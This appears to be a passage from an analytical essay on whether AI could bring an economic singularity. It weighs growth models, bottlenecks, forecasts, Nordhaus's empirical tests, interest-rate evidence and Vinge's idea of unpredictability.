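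Erdil and Besiroglu note that any value of a above 0.68 is enough for output in the model to reach infinity. About a third of production could therefore depend on things nobody can make more of, such as land, without preventing this. The requirement is surprisingly weak, which is one reason they think explosive growth is hard to rule out.

Work published in 2026 divides research into sectors, where progress in one sector can speed up progress in others. If each 1% improvement in AI software led directly to a further 0.7% improvement, that loop alone would fade out. But if the same 1% also improved chips by 0.5%, and each 1% improvement in chips improved software by 0.7%, the route through chips would add 0.35%. The total would be 1.05%, so progress would accelerate even though neither field could sustain it alone.

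*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for networks of this kind. It combines the links between research sectors with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Korinek, a co-author, described his latest paper to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, and said that fully automating AI research might bring "a singularity, a really significant growth explosion" in as little as three years. Both periods start when the research is automated, which hasn't happened yet, and Korinek uses "singularity" more loosely than its mathematical meaning.

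Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier essay that drew on the same project, estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software research alone, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for building more chips. These are judgements about AI progress, not economic output.

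Such results are uncertain, partly because the most important number in the theory is still largely a guess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with the economic loop included, as a task for future research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that software research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, either of which could slow it down. AEI argues more broadly that economists simplify their models to explain a particular setting, and that they can trust those simplifications less the further they take a model from that setting.

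The forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests. Trammell observes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people in the effective altruism community who predict AI's impact with a growth model nearly always use a semi-endogenous one, in which ideas get harder to find and growth depends on adding researchers. Semi-endogenous models are one of two main approaches in current growth theory.

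If each loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in finite time. Ord adds that the growth rate would rise by less each year as research approached machine speed, so a singular curve that fitted the first half of the rise well would overshoot the second half.

### What one task that machines can't do would cost

All these models give very different results if some essential work can't be automated. Suppose machines can't do a task that accounts for 20% of spending, and nothing can replace that task. If every other task needed no resources, the economy could move all its workers into the remaining one and produce five times as much as before. Better machines could not raise output any further, because each unit would still need a fifth of the resources it needed before.

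The argument depends mostly on the claim that "nothing can replace it". The elasticity of substitution measures how easily people and firms can use more of one thing to make up for less of another. At zero, they need things in fixed proportions, like one driver per taxi. At one, the share of spending on each task stays the same however prices change. Above one, people shift spending towards whatever gets cheaper.

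If x is the cost of the automated tasks compared with today and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

1 / (0.8 · x^(1−σ) + 0.2)^(1/(1−σ))

(At σ = 1 the formula doesn't apply, and the factor is 1 divided by x^0.8.) The table gives the results, assuming displaced workers can move to the task machines can't do.

| Elasticity of substitution | Other tasks 10 times as cheap | Other tasks 100 times as cheap | Other tasks free |
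|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.9-fold | 12.8-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 23.8-fold | 625-fold |
| 0.9 | 6.0-fold | 33.1-fold | 9.8 million-fold |
| 1 | 6.3-fold | 39.8-fold | No limit |
| 2 | 8.2-fold | 80.2-fold | No limit |

As the last column shows, whether output can approach infinity depends almost entirely on the elasticity, and any value below one puts a ceiling on output. But the ceilings are a poor guide to the first few decades. When machines cut the cost of the other tasks to a tenth, output rises between about fourfold and eightfold across the whole range of elasticities. Output can also grow very fast on the way to a ceiling. At 30% a year, an economy would take about six years to grow fivefold and twelve to grow 25-fold.

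If workers can't move into or out of the essential task, the ceiling on output is a fifth as high at every elasticity below one. At an elasticity of zero, free machines would then add nothing to output, because people would already be doing as much of the essential task as they could.

With an elasticity below one, the stubborn task also takes up a growing share of total spending. In the first row, its share rises from 20% to 71% when the other tasks become ten times as cheap. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services that are hard to improve keep getting relatively more expensive. As the share approaches 100%, the economy's growth rate approaches that of its slowest essential part.

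In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use this effect to explain how automation could continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. Every year machines take over some of the tasks that people still do, which raises the share of income going to the owners of machines, but the tasks that machines already do get cheaper, which lowers that share. The two changes can cancel out, so growth can stay steady and that share can stay well below 100%, even when automation is nearly complete. They find that similar bottlenecks in research can prevent explosive growth. If every drug needs a trial in human patients that lasts several years, a million more AI chemists won't speed up drug development much.

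### How exploding capabilities could bring only 4–5% growth

The arithmetic of bottlenecks largely explains Moll and Imas's position. Suppose that half of today's spending is on things AI can't do, nothing can replace them, and AI makes everything else free within 15 years. Even with such a large technical advance, output would only double over that period, which is growth of 4.7% a year.

Moll and Imas don't use this example, and their argument is broader. They list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth, all of which they think have to hold:

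- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and don't shift their money to messy jobs, services they want from another person, or scarce physical inputs.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself grow explosively.

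If each of the five assumptions had a 70% chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be only a 17% chance that all five held. They aren't independent, though. For example, very capable robots would both speed up automation and reduce the number of messy jobs left over.

The last assumption also seems unnecessary in theory. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone raises growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of AI workers, growth exceeds 30% without any technological progress. Moll and Imas could reply that machines won't become cheap and capable enough within their timeframe of 10 to 15 years unless research is automated, which may well be true but is a claim about timing.

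Their argument is only about timing. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, and they say their own numbers are enormously uncertain. They also suspect that AI researchers extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. A programmer whose job has changed completely in two years may forget how many people work in kitchens and on building sites.

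Moll has bet against explosive growth. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and another sceptic lose $240,000 if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they win $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, someone who thought such a year had only a 25% chance of happening would still expect to profit by betting on it. MacAskill's side therefore doesn't need to think explosive growth is likely, so the bet shows less disagreement than its name suggests.

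### Whether cheaper computation means more spending on it

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) approaches the bottleneck question from the buyer's side, asking how much more computation people buy when its price falls. The elasticity of demand measures this as the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1% fall in price.

| Elasticity of demand | Quantity bought | Total spending |
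|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

According to Quiggin, the elasticity has been so close to one for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If superintelligent agents push the elasticity well above one, AI will take over the economy. If they don't, some fields such as coding and mathematics will change radically while others change little, and most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at present, but says nobody can be sure.

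For a product that makes up a small part of spending, the elasticity of demand is nearly the same as the elasticity of substitution between that product and everything else. Quiggin's knife-edge, at an elasticity of one, is therefore the same boundary that separates limited from unlimited output in the bottleneck table. His version is easier to observe because companies know their prices and how much they sell.

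It also explains how AI can grow very fast without much effect on GDP. Korinek told Cole that by some measures AI production has been growing by more than 2,000% a year, but that "you can't really see AI anywhere" in the major economic statistics. If a product accounts for a thousandth of all spending and stays at that share, increasing its quantity by 2,000% in a year adds only about 0.3% to output.

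Low demand would also weaken the feedback. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, growth accelerates partly because higher output funds more research. AI companies can't fund much of that research if their revenue shrinks every time they cut prices.

Quiggin attached these remarks to an essay he wrote in 2005, after Kurzweil's book reached him from America. His copy took six weeks to arrive, about as long as his great-grandfather would have had to wait, although by then Quiggin could download many other books in minutes. The story makes a fair point about bottlenecks, but they can last for decades and then disappear. Almost nobody now has to wait for a ship to read a new book, because electronic books turned out to be a good enough substitute.

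### Why others expect faster growth

Most of the arguments for faster growth predate Moll and Imas's essay but bear on the same assumptions. The most important is that critics keep describing partial automation when the forecasts are about full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint about the idea that people will insist on goods made by humans. They think this idea fails to take seriously an AI that could replace people across a wide range of work. Labour stops being a bottleneck if no essential task requires people.

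This is a good reply to anyone who says that explosive growth is impossible, but a weaker one to Moll and Imas, who would ask how soon full automation will arrive. It also doesn't deal with scarce land, energy or minerals, which aren't labour and which Erdil and Besiroglu list among the reasons not to be confident.

Robots matter most on this timescale. The Korea Times lists care for children and the elderly, construction, hospitality and personal services as work that AI will hardly affect, and nearly all of it is manual. Acemoglu also expects construction and manufacturing to take longer to automate because of the limits of robotics. In the earlier example, half of spending is on tasks that AI can't do and the rest becomes free within 15 years. If capable robots cut the share that AI can't do to 20%, average growth over the period rises from 4.7% to 11.3%, and if they cut it to 5%, growth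 reaches 22%. A large part of the disagreement over whether growth would be 4% or 20% therefore depends on how much physical and personal work machines can do by about 2040, which we can't work out from economic theory.

Automated research might bring the robots sooner. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much of Moll and Imas's doubt is about whether it will, but the feedback might speed automation up because AI researchers could work on robotics as well as on AI. In the simulation, the other sectors need only 5% automation, far less than in a world full of robots. The result is hard to compare with Trammell and Korinek's warning that automating research may not be enough in isolation, because the simulation also includes some automation elsewhere and an economic feedback loop. Korinek is an author of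 both papers and now also leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, a company with an interest in the answer.

New goods could weaken bottlenecks too. Calculations based on today's spending assume that people will keep wanting roughly the same things. Clark, who himself said the $44 trillion figure sounded far-fetched, said that growth on that scale would need new industries and inventions, Financial Express reports. If people came to spend half of their money on new things that machines make without human help, a task that used to take 20% of spending would take only 10%, and its fixed-proportions ceiling would rise from fivefold to tenfold. But new goods can also create new bottlenecks, since people might spend their new wealth on live performances, private tutors or houses with a view.

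GDP may not measure the benefits of new goods well. Trammell goes further in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. He thinks that, of two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one where GDP grew more slowly.

Davidson also makes an argument from ignorance that doesn't depend on any of these models. He argues that growth rates have risen a great deal over the past ten thousand years, and that they haven't been steady in the leading economies for long enough, at about 150 years, to rule out another rise. He reports a survey of experts who were 90% sure that growth in output per person would average less than 5% up to 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't ask them directly about explosive growth.

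The people who take explosive growth most seriously aren't especially confident about it either. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Someone could consistently accept those odds for the century and agree with Moll and Imas about the next 15 years.

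### From assumptions to growth paths

The table assumes that the economy keeps investing, since the growth rates in the models fall if saving does.

| Assumptions | Growth path |
|---|---|
| Machines take over some tasks and automation then stops | One-off rise in output, then the old growth rate |
| Machines take over more tasks every year, but essential human tasks always remain and the elasticity is below one | Steady growth is possible, even with nearly complete automation |
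| All tasks except one essential task become free, and the elasticity is below one | Possibly very fast growth for some years, up to a ceiling |
| Machines do all production and technology stands still | Faster exponential growth at the rate s · A − δ |
| Machines do all production and people improve technology at a steady pace | Growth rate rises without limit, but output is never infinite |
| Machines do part of the research, below the threshold where b · f equals d | Growth rises as automation spreads, then settles at a higher rate |
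| Machines do production and research, a + b/d is above one, and improvements take effect at once | Output becomes infinite at a finite date |
| The same, but each loop takes some minimum time | Growth rises, stays finite, and may settle at a very high rate |

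## Looking for signs in economic data

Some of these paths would show up in ordinary statistics, even though nobody can directly observe which one an economy is on. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, identified signs to look for and checked for them in American data. He wanted other people to be able to keep the results up to date. His threshold for a singularity is growth of 20% a year.

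### Two routes to faster growth

Bottlenecks are central to Nordhaus's model too. Cheaper computing greatly raises growth only if the elasticity of substitution is above one, so that people switch to information as it gets cheaper.

On the demand side, consumers shift their spending toward the sector that improves faster. Suppose productivity grows by 10% a year in making information and not at all in making handicrafts. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts rises by 2.5% a year. Nordhaus finds that this is close to what happened to computers, whose share rose from about 2% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later. At that pace, information would take more than 150 years to get from 2% of spending to half. Consumption in this example could never grow faster than the 10% a year at which information productivity improves, so the demand side alone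 would not reach his threshold.

On the supply side, firms replace labour with information capital such as computers and software. This route is much more powerful because the economy can use its output to make more of that capital. The growth equation is

growth of output = β · (h + k) + (1 − β) · n

where β is capital's share of income, h is how fast capital improves, k is how fast its quantity grows, and n is the growth of labour. If β is 80%, h is 10%, k is 15% and labour is constant, output grows by 20% a year. With an elasticity above one, β keeps rising towards 100%, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises k.

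In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10%, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers end up with a tiny share of income, but by year 80 their wages are growing by 200% a year. Kendiukhov objects that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish between finite-time and infinite-time singularities. The model itself produces a Type I explosion, so output never becomes infinite.

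### Seven tests

Nordhaus has one test for the demand side, which uses official figures on about 90 categories of consumer spending, going back to 1929. He checked whether the categories that became relatively cheaper took a larger share of spending. Over the whole period, they took a smaller share. In a group of well-measured industries, the effect slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol. The pattern reversed between 1990 and 2013, but the reversal was weak and could be due to chance.

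The other six tests concern the supply side. The first uses multifactor productivity, which is output compared with labour and capital together.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, and no speed-up since 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
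| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Information equipment and intellectual property made up 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
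| Wage growth speeds up | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the trends behind the two positive results. He projected that capital's share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near. The revised journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), still put 20% growth at least 100 years away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

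The negative results are more convincing than the dates. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objects that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. The dates also come from extending straight-line trends, although the model describes acceleration. If capital improved by 30% a year instead of 10%, its share in the same model would rise from 47% (about today's level) to 80% in less than 23 years. Nordhaus calls his projection primitive, and it can't account for technologies that arrive after the data end.

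Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* emphasises that the data contradict four of the model's six supply-side predictions. The tests can't show whether the model is wrong or describes an economy that doesn't exist yet.

### The same indicators in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. So far this looks like a return to normal. To signal a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, productivity growth would have to keep climbing, to 4%, then 8% and beyond, and not fall back when a boom ended.

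Capital's share of income is the most relevant indicator for someone who expects a singularity. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% is counted here as capital's share. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 70 years, close to his original date. To reach 80% by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year. Under his growth equation, capital would have to grow by about 42% a year, counting both quantity and quality, for output to grow by 20%, assuming that capital's share is 47% and hours grow by 0.4% a year.

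A rising capital share is ambiguous evidence, though, because big firms gaining market power could raise it without any AI. Nordhaus admits that he doesn't know why the share rose. In his model, wages should accelerate at the same time. The capital share is now at a record, but real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the past year, so the data fit only part of the pattern.

The productivity release doesn't cover investment in computing, and Nordhaus's series on it ends in 2012, before the current spending on data centres. That spending would have to keep growing faster than the rest of the economy until information capital made up most of the capital stock, up from about a tenth. Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% of the stock in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% by 2012, even though computers improved rapidly throughout.

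The price of computing is a poor signal by itself. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard calculation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012, but economic growth didn't accelerate. (He seems to be using a logarithmic scale, on which 53% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 41%.) A better sign would be the price of capital goods in general falling relative to wages at something like the rate computer prices do, perhaps 10% a year or more, compared with 0.5% in the last period he studied.

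### What long-term interest rates could reveal

Economic statistics describe the past, whereas bond prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. Expecting to be much richer makes people save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula is a more general version of the one in Hanson's investment model:

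real interest rate ≈ p + γ · g

Here p is again impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If p is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should reach even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

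Interest rates would also rise if investors expected AI to kill everyone, because they would have no reason to save. An observer therefore can't tell from high rates whether investors expect fast growth or extinction. Share prices are even harder to interpret, because fast growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They admit that these are only correlations and that the data points overlap. They got similar results using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years. None of this evidence comes from an economy that was about to grow by 30% a year, so it is much better evidence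 for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong. A third possibility is that investors think explosive growth is possible but not very likely. The payment from a 30-year bond would be worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone were a hundred times richer by then, but would keep its usual value in a normal future. Investors who think the two futures equally likely will pay about half the usual price for the bond, which raises its yearly return by about 2.3 percentage points. If they give explosive growth a 10% chance, the return rises by only 0.35 points. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they may still think it has a one-in-ten chance.

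Their bond data end in 2022, so a reader applying the test now could start with the current yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds. A yield in double figures would be hard to explain without something extraordinary, but a rise of one or two percentage points could come from government borrowing or from companies competing for money to build data centres.

AI could also raise interest rates for a reason that has little to do with growth. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which households that are richer when AI arrives control more of the automated labour. In the model, competition to build wealth before then pushes interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

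Or interest rates might not rise even if investors do expect fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth mostly means more of what people already have, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it brings a cure for ageing that they would pay almost anything for, they may want to save for it. Nordhaus even writes that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This seems to contradict his equations, in which each dollar of capital produces more every year and so should earn a higher return.

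### How the figures can mislead

An investment boom can raise GDP and output per hour without any improvement in technology. A new data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. If capital's exponent is 0.3, giving each worker 10% more equipment raises output per hour by 2.9%. Multifactor productivity accounts for the added equipment, which is why Nordhaus preferred it, but the quarterly headlines use output per hour. Anyone reading the data should also discount growth caused by the business cycle. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* attributes fast American growth in 2004 to the start of a housing bubble and in 2021 to the recovery from the pandemic.

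Figures for a single quarter are close to useless. The January release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annualised 4.9%, but growth over the whole year was 1.9%. Revisions can also change what the data appear to show. In autumn 2026, the Bureau raised its estimate of 2025 productivity growth for businesses outside farming from 2.1% to 2.3%, but cut its estimate for non-financial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. The figure of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026 suggests a sharp fall within six months, but part of the difference may come from the revision in between.

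Free and improved goods are a more serious problem, because GDP counts a free map or chatbot at its price, which is zero. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, thought that statisticians were missing a productivity explosion for this reason. Nordhaus replies that businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If free internet services help an airline fill its planes, the gain shows up in the airline's output. Statisticians can entirely miss gains only in the part that consumers buy, about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus says that if they underestimated productivity growth in that part by 10 percentage points a year, they would miss 0.025 points of growth in the whole economy, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% of 10).

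His estimate for free services also looks too low. He assumes that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, a third of it for personal use, and gain $9 an hour more than they would from doing something else. He gets about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of GDP, but these assumptions give about $400 billion, or roughly 2%. If that value built up over 20 years, statisticians missed about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, compared with his estimate of 0.04.

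With both corrections, measurement error could hide about a third of a percentage point of growth a year. That's a lot when productivity is growing by 1.3%, but it's small compared with 20% growth. Errors of this kind are also old. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the unmeasured benefits of earlier inventions, such as indoor plumbing and antibiotics, were far larger than those of information technology. To hide an acceleration, the errors would have to be getting worse. That might happen if AI gave people excellent free medical advice, since GDP could then fall as they stopped paying doctors.

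Delays between invention and use affect all of Nordhaus's tests. Firms have to retrain people and rebuild processes before a new technology raises output, and at first that work takes up working hours without producing anything to sell. By his definition, there is no singularity until growth speeds up, so a negative result during the delay is still correct. But anyone worried about what the machines can do would get a late warning from these tests.

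## Judging whether events could still be predicted, and whether smarter machines are required

Vinge cared most about whether people can foresee what comes next and whether minds greater than theirs are causing it. Growth statistics measure neither, so each needs its own tests.

### Why greater minds might defeat forecasts

Vinge notes that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can try things out. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such trials even faster to leave people about as far behind as people have left other animals. People could then predict events little better than a rabbit can predict what farmers will do next year.

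He also reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their best extrapolations kept ending in something unknowable. This is fairly weak evidence that forecasting would fail, since a forecaster may need to predict only a number, not the characters and scenes that a novel requires.

The argument depends on the claim that nobody can know what a smarter mind will do without being as smart. Chess seems to support this strongly. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains, anyone who knew in advance exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) claims to have proved that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a smarter-than-human system's specific actions.

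Vinge, however, distinguishes between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one differs in some deeper way. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, then people could presumably follow any thought of a sped-up human mind, given enough time, though they would struggle to keep up with its speed. Only a strongly superhuman mind would then make the future impossible for people to predict.

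Vinge maintained for years that what would follow a singularity could not be predicted. According to Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he began a later talk by saying that a singularity in the next few decades was still the most likely outcome, and that what came after it was unknowable. Yet in a reply to critics in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) admits that he likes to speculate about what would follow, usually after acknowledging that he has no business doing so.

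### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people can often predict where a process will end without being able to predict any of the steps. He can't predict former world chess champion Garry Kasparov's next move, but he is confident that Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster. Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns but knows the car will arrive at the airport.

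An opponent who picks moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, yet we can predict that this opponent will lose. So being unable to predict the moves is very little evidence of whether we can predict the result.

Economic output is an outcome in this sense. People can expect firms with a million cheap new researchers to invent more without foreseeing particular inventions. But Yudkowsky's predictions work because he knows what Kasparov and the driver want and how good they are at getting it, and people may not know what superhuman machines want. Arbital points out that a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't upset the board. Outside chess, there are fewer rules that a player can't break, so people can predict outcomes without foreseeing moves only as far as they understand what the machines are trying to do.

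In a 1998 publication, Hanson objected that the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no sharp horizon where prediction suddenly fails. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they can't handle abstract ideas at all. Since people can handle such ideas, and groups of people understand things that no single member does, he saw little reason to think that new kinds of mind would be beyond explanation.

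He also kept using ordinary economics to analyze the period after the change. Econlib quotes him on two forces that compete in every economic era: ideas get harder to find, but a larger economy can explore more of them. Neither force depends on who the innovators are. Physics would also limit a superhuman mind, which, as far as anybody knows, still couldn't send a signal faster than light.

Vinge partly agreed. In a comment on the IEEE Spectrum article, which Hanson quotes, he said that concentrating on economics had produced "spectacular insights" and avoided much of the weirdness, but that some still appeared in the later part. Constraints such as physical limits on growth are real but often too loose to help with prediction. A finance minister can't work out what to expect in 2045 just from knowing that growth must eventually meet those limits.

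### Turning "unpredictable" into something to measure

The spread of expert forecasts is the easiest evidence to collect. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is Acemoglu's, at 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The highest, 30%, is more than 400 times as large and comes from GATE, a model built by Ege Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI.

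That ratio exaggerates the disagreement. If each range counts as its midpoint, half of the estimates are below about 0.7 percentage points, and 12 of the 14 are no higher than 2.8. The other two, 18% and 30%, are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, as Cunningham's summaries show. The estimates also cover different things, including American productivity, European productivity and world output. Added to 2% annual growth, the lower 12 imply an economy 23% to 60% larger after ten years, a range that a pension planner could probably plan for. At 30% growth, the economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years.

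People who work on AI tend to give high figures for economic growth. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10–15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. They also cite Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to allow for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

Disagreement on this scale still isn't the kind of ignorance Vinge meant. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces it to three specific assumptions, each leading to predictions that people can already check. If that is right, the disagreement should shrink as evidence comes in. It would be much more worrying if forecasters still disagreed as much after watching AI spread through the economy for ten years.

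The survey by Karger and his colleagues measures spread better, because everybody answered the same questions. According to the working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of the five groups expected American growth of 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Although the groups agreed closely, respondents were still quite uncertain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, when economists imagined very rapid progress in AI, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, but the range they were 80% sure of ran from 1% to 7%. Over 23 years, an economy would become 26% larger at 1% growth and almost five times as large at 7%.

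Close agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they can predict events. *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past predictions about when AI would arrive, found that people tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead and that no category of predictor stood out. If experts in every decade say AI is 20 years away, they agree closely, but their forecasts don't help predict when it will arrive.

A judge therefore has to compare the forecast ranges with what happens. If forecasters are 80% sure of their ranges, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them. The ranges also have to be narrow enough to inform decisions, since anyone can capture 80% of outcomes with a range as wide as anything from a halving of output to a tenfold rise. By this standard, the future has become unpredictable when even the narrowest ranges that capture the right share of outcomes are too wide to affect any decision.

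Another test compares the experts' forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that growth will equal its average over the past ten years. The judge scores both at one year ahead, two years, five years and so on, to find how far ahead the experts are still more accurate than the baseline. Karger's survey allows a comparison of this kind, with a median forecast of 2.5% against the usual 2.0%. However, the half-point gap is small enough that one good or bad year could decide which is more accurate.

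However, the baseline test can make experts look most skilful just as forecasts are getting worse. In an economy that reliably grows by 2% a year, experts can hardly beat the baseline however far ahead they forecast, even though everyone can predict growth decades ahead. If growth suddenly jumps to 15%, the baseline is off by 13 percentage points, and an expert who guessed 9% easily beats it despite being off by six. It is safer to also measure how far ahead the better of the two forecasts stays within a fixed margin of error, such as two percentage points.

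The test closest to Vinge's own wording is whether known models keep working, since he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". To apply it, the judge has to freeze a model before the period begins and check whether its errors grow, because an analyst who refits the model every year can make it fit almost anything.

The kind of forecasting error also matters, because Vinge's criterion requires a failure that can't be fixed by changing a number in the model. In the production equation Y = A · Kᵃ · L¹⁻ᵃ, with an exponent a of 0.3, 20% more machines raise output by 5.6%. If automation pushed the exponent up to 0.9, the same increase would raise output by 17.8%. Forecasts based on the old exponent would be badly wrong, but economists could keep the equation and update the exponent. Some of the survey respondents who expected the fastest growth gave examples of what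 a deeper failure might involve, writing that US GDP might stop being a relevant measure or that the United States might no longer exist.

### How far ahead is far enough

Suppose that forecasts hold only until output doubles, because by then the economy is unlike any the forecaster has seen. Forecasts would then hold for about 23 years at 3% annual growth, about five years at 15%, and one year at 100%.

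A one-year horizon would ruin many plans. A power station that takes six years to build would open in an economy 64 times as large as when construction began. But people who can see a year ahead can still set a budget, hire staff and correct their mistakes often. They lose the benefit of foresight only when the horizon is shorter than the time they need to respond. A pension fund might reach that point at growth of 5% or 10%, while an online shop that changes its prices every night might never reach it.

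An economy might grow too fast for people to follow yet seem rather slow to the faster minds doing most of its work. If output doubles every month and a mind thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, that mind would experience each doubling as taking 83 years.

The rule of one doubling is a guess, and some things don't speed up with output. For example, everybody who will be 40 in 2066 will have been born by the end of 2026, so a forecaster can still put an upper limit on their number, whatever happens to GDP.

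On a path of singular growth, the prediction horizon shrinks to zero. With r = 2, each doubling takes half of the time left before output would become infinite, so an observer who can predict one doubling ahead can always see halfway to that date. That is five years ahead when ten years remain, and six months ahead when one year remains. In this case, the mathematical definition does produce something like Vinge's wall, without requiring a superhuman mind.

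### Growth that somebody's model predicted

If explosive growth happens as an economic model predicted, it is hardly evidence that all models have failed.

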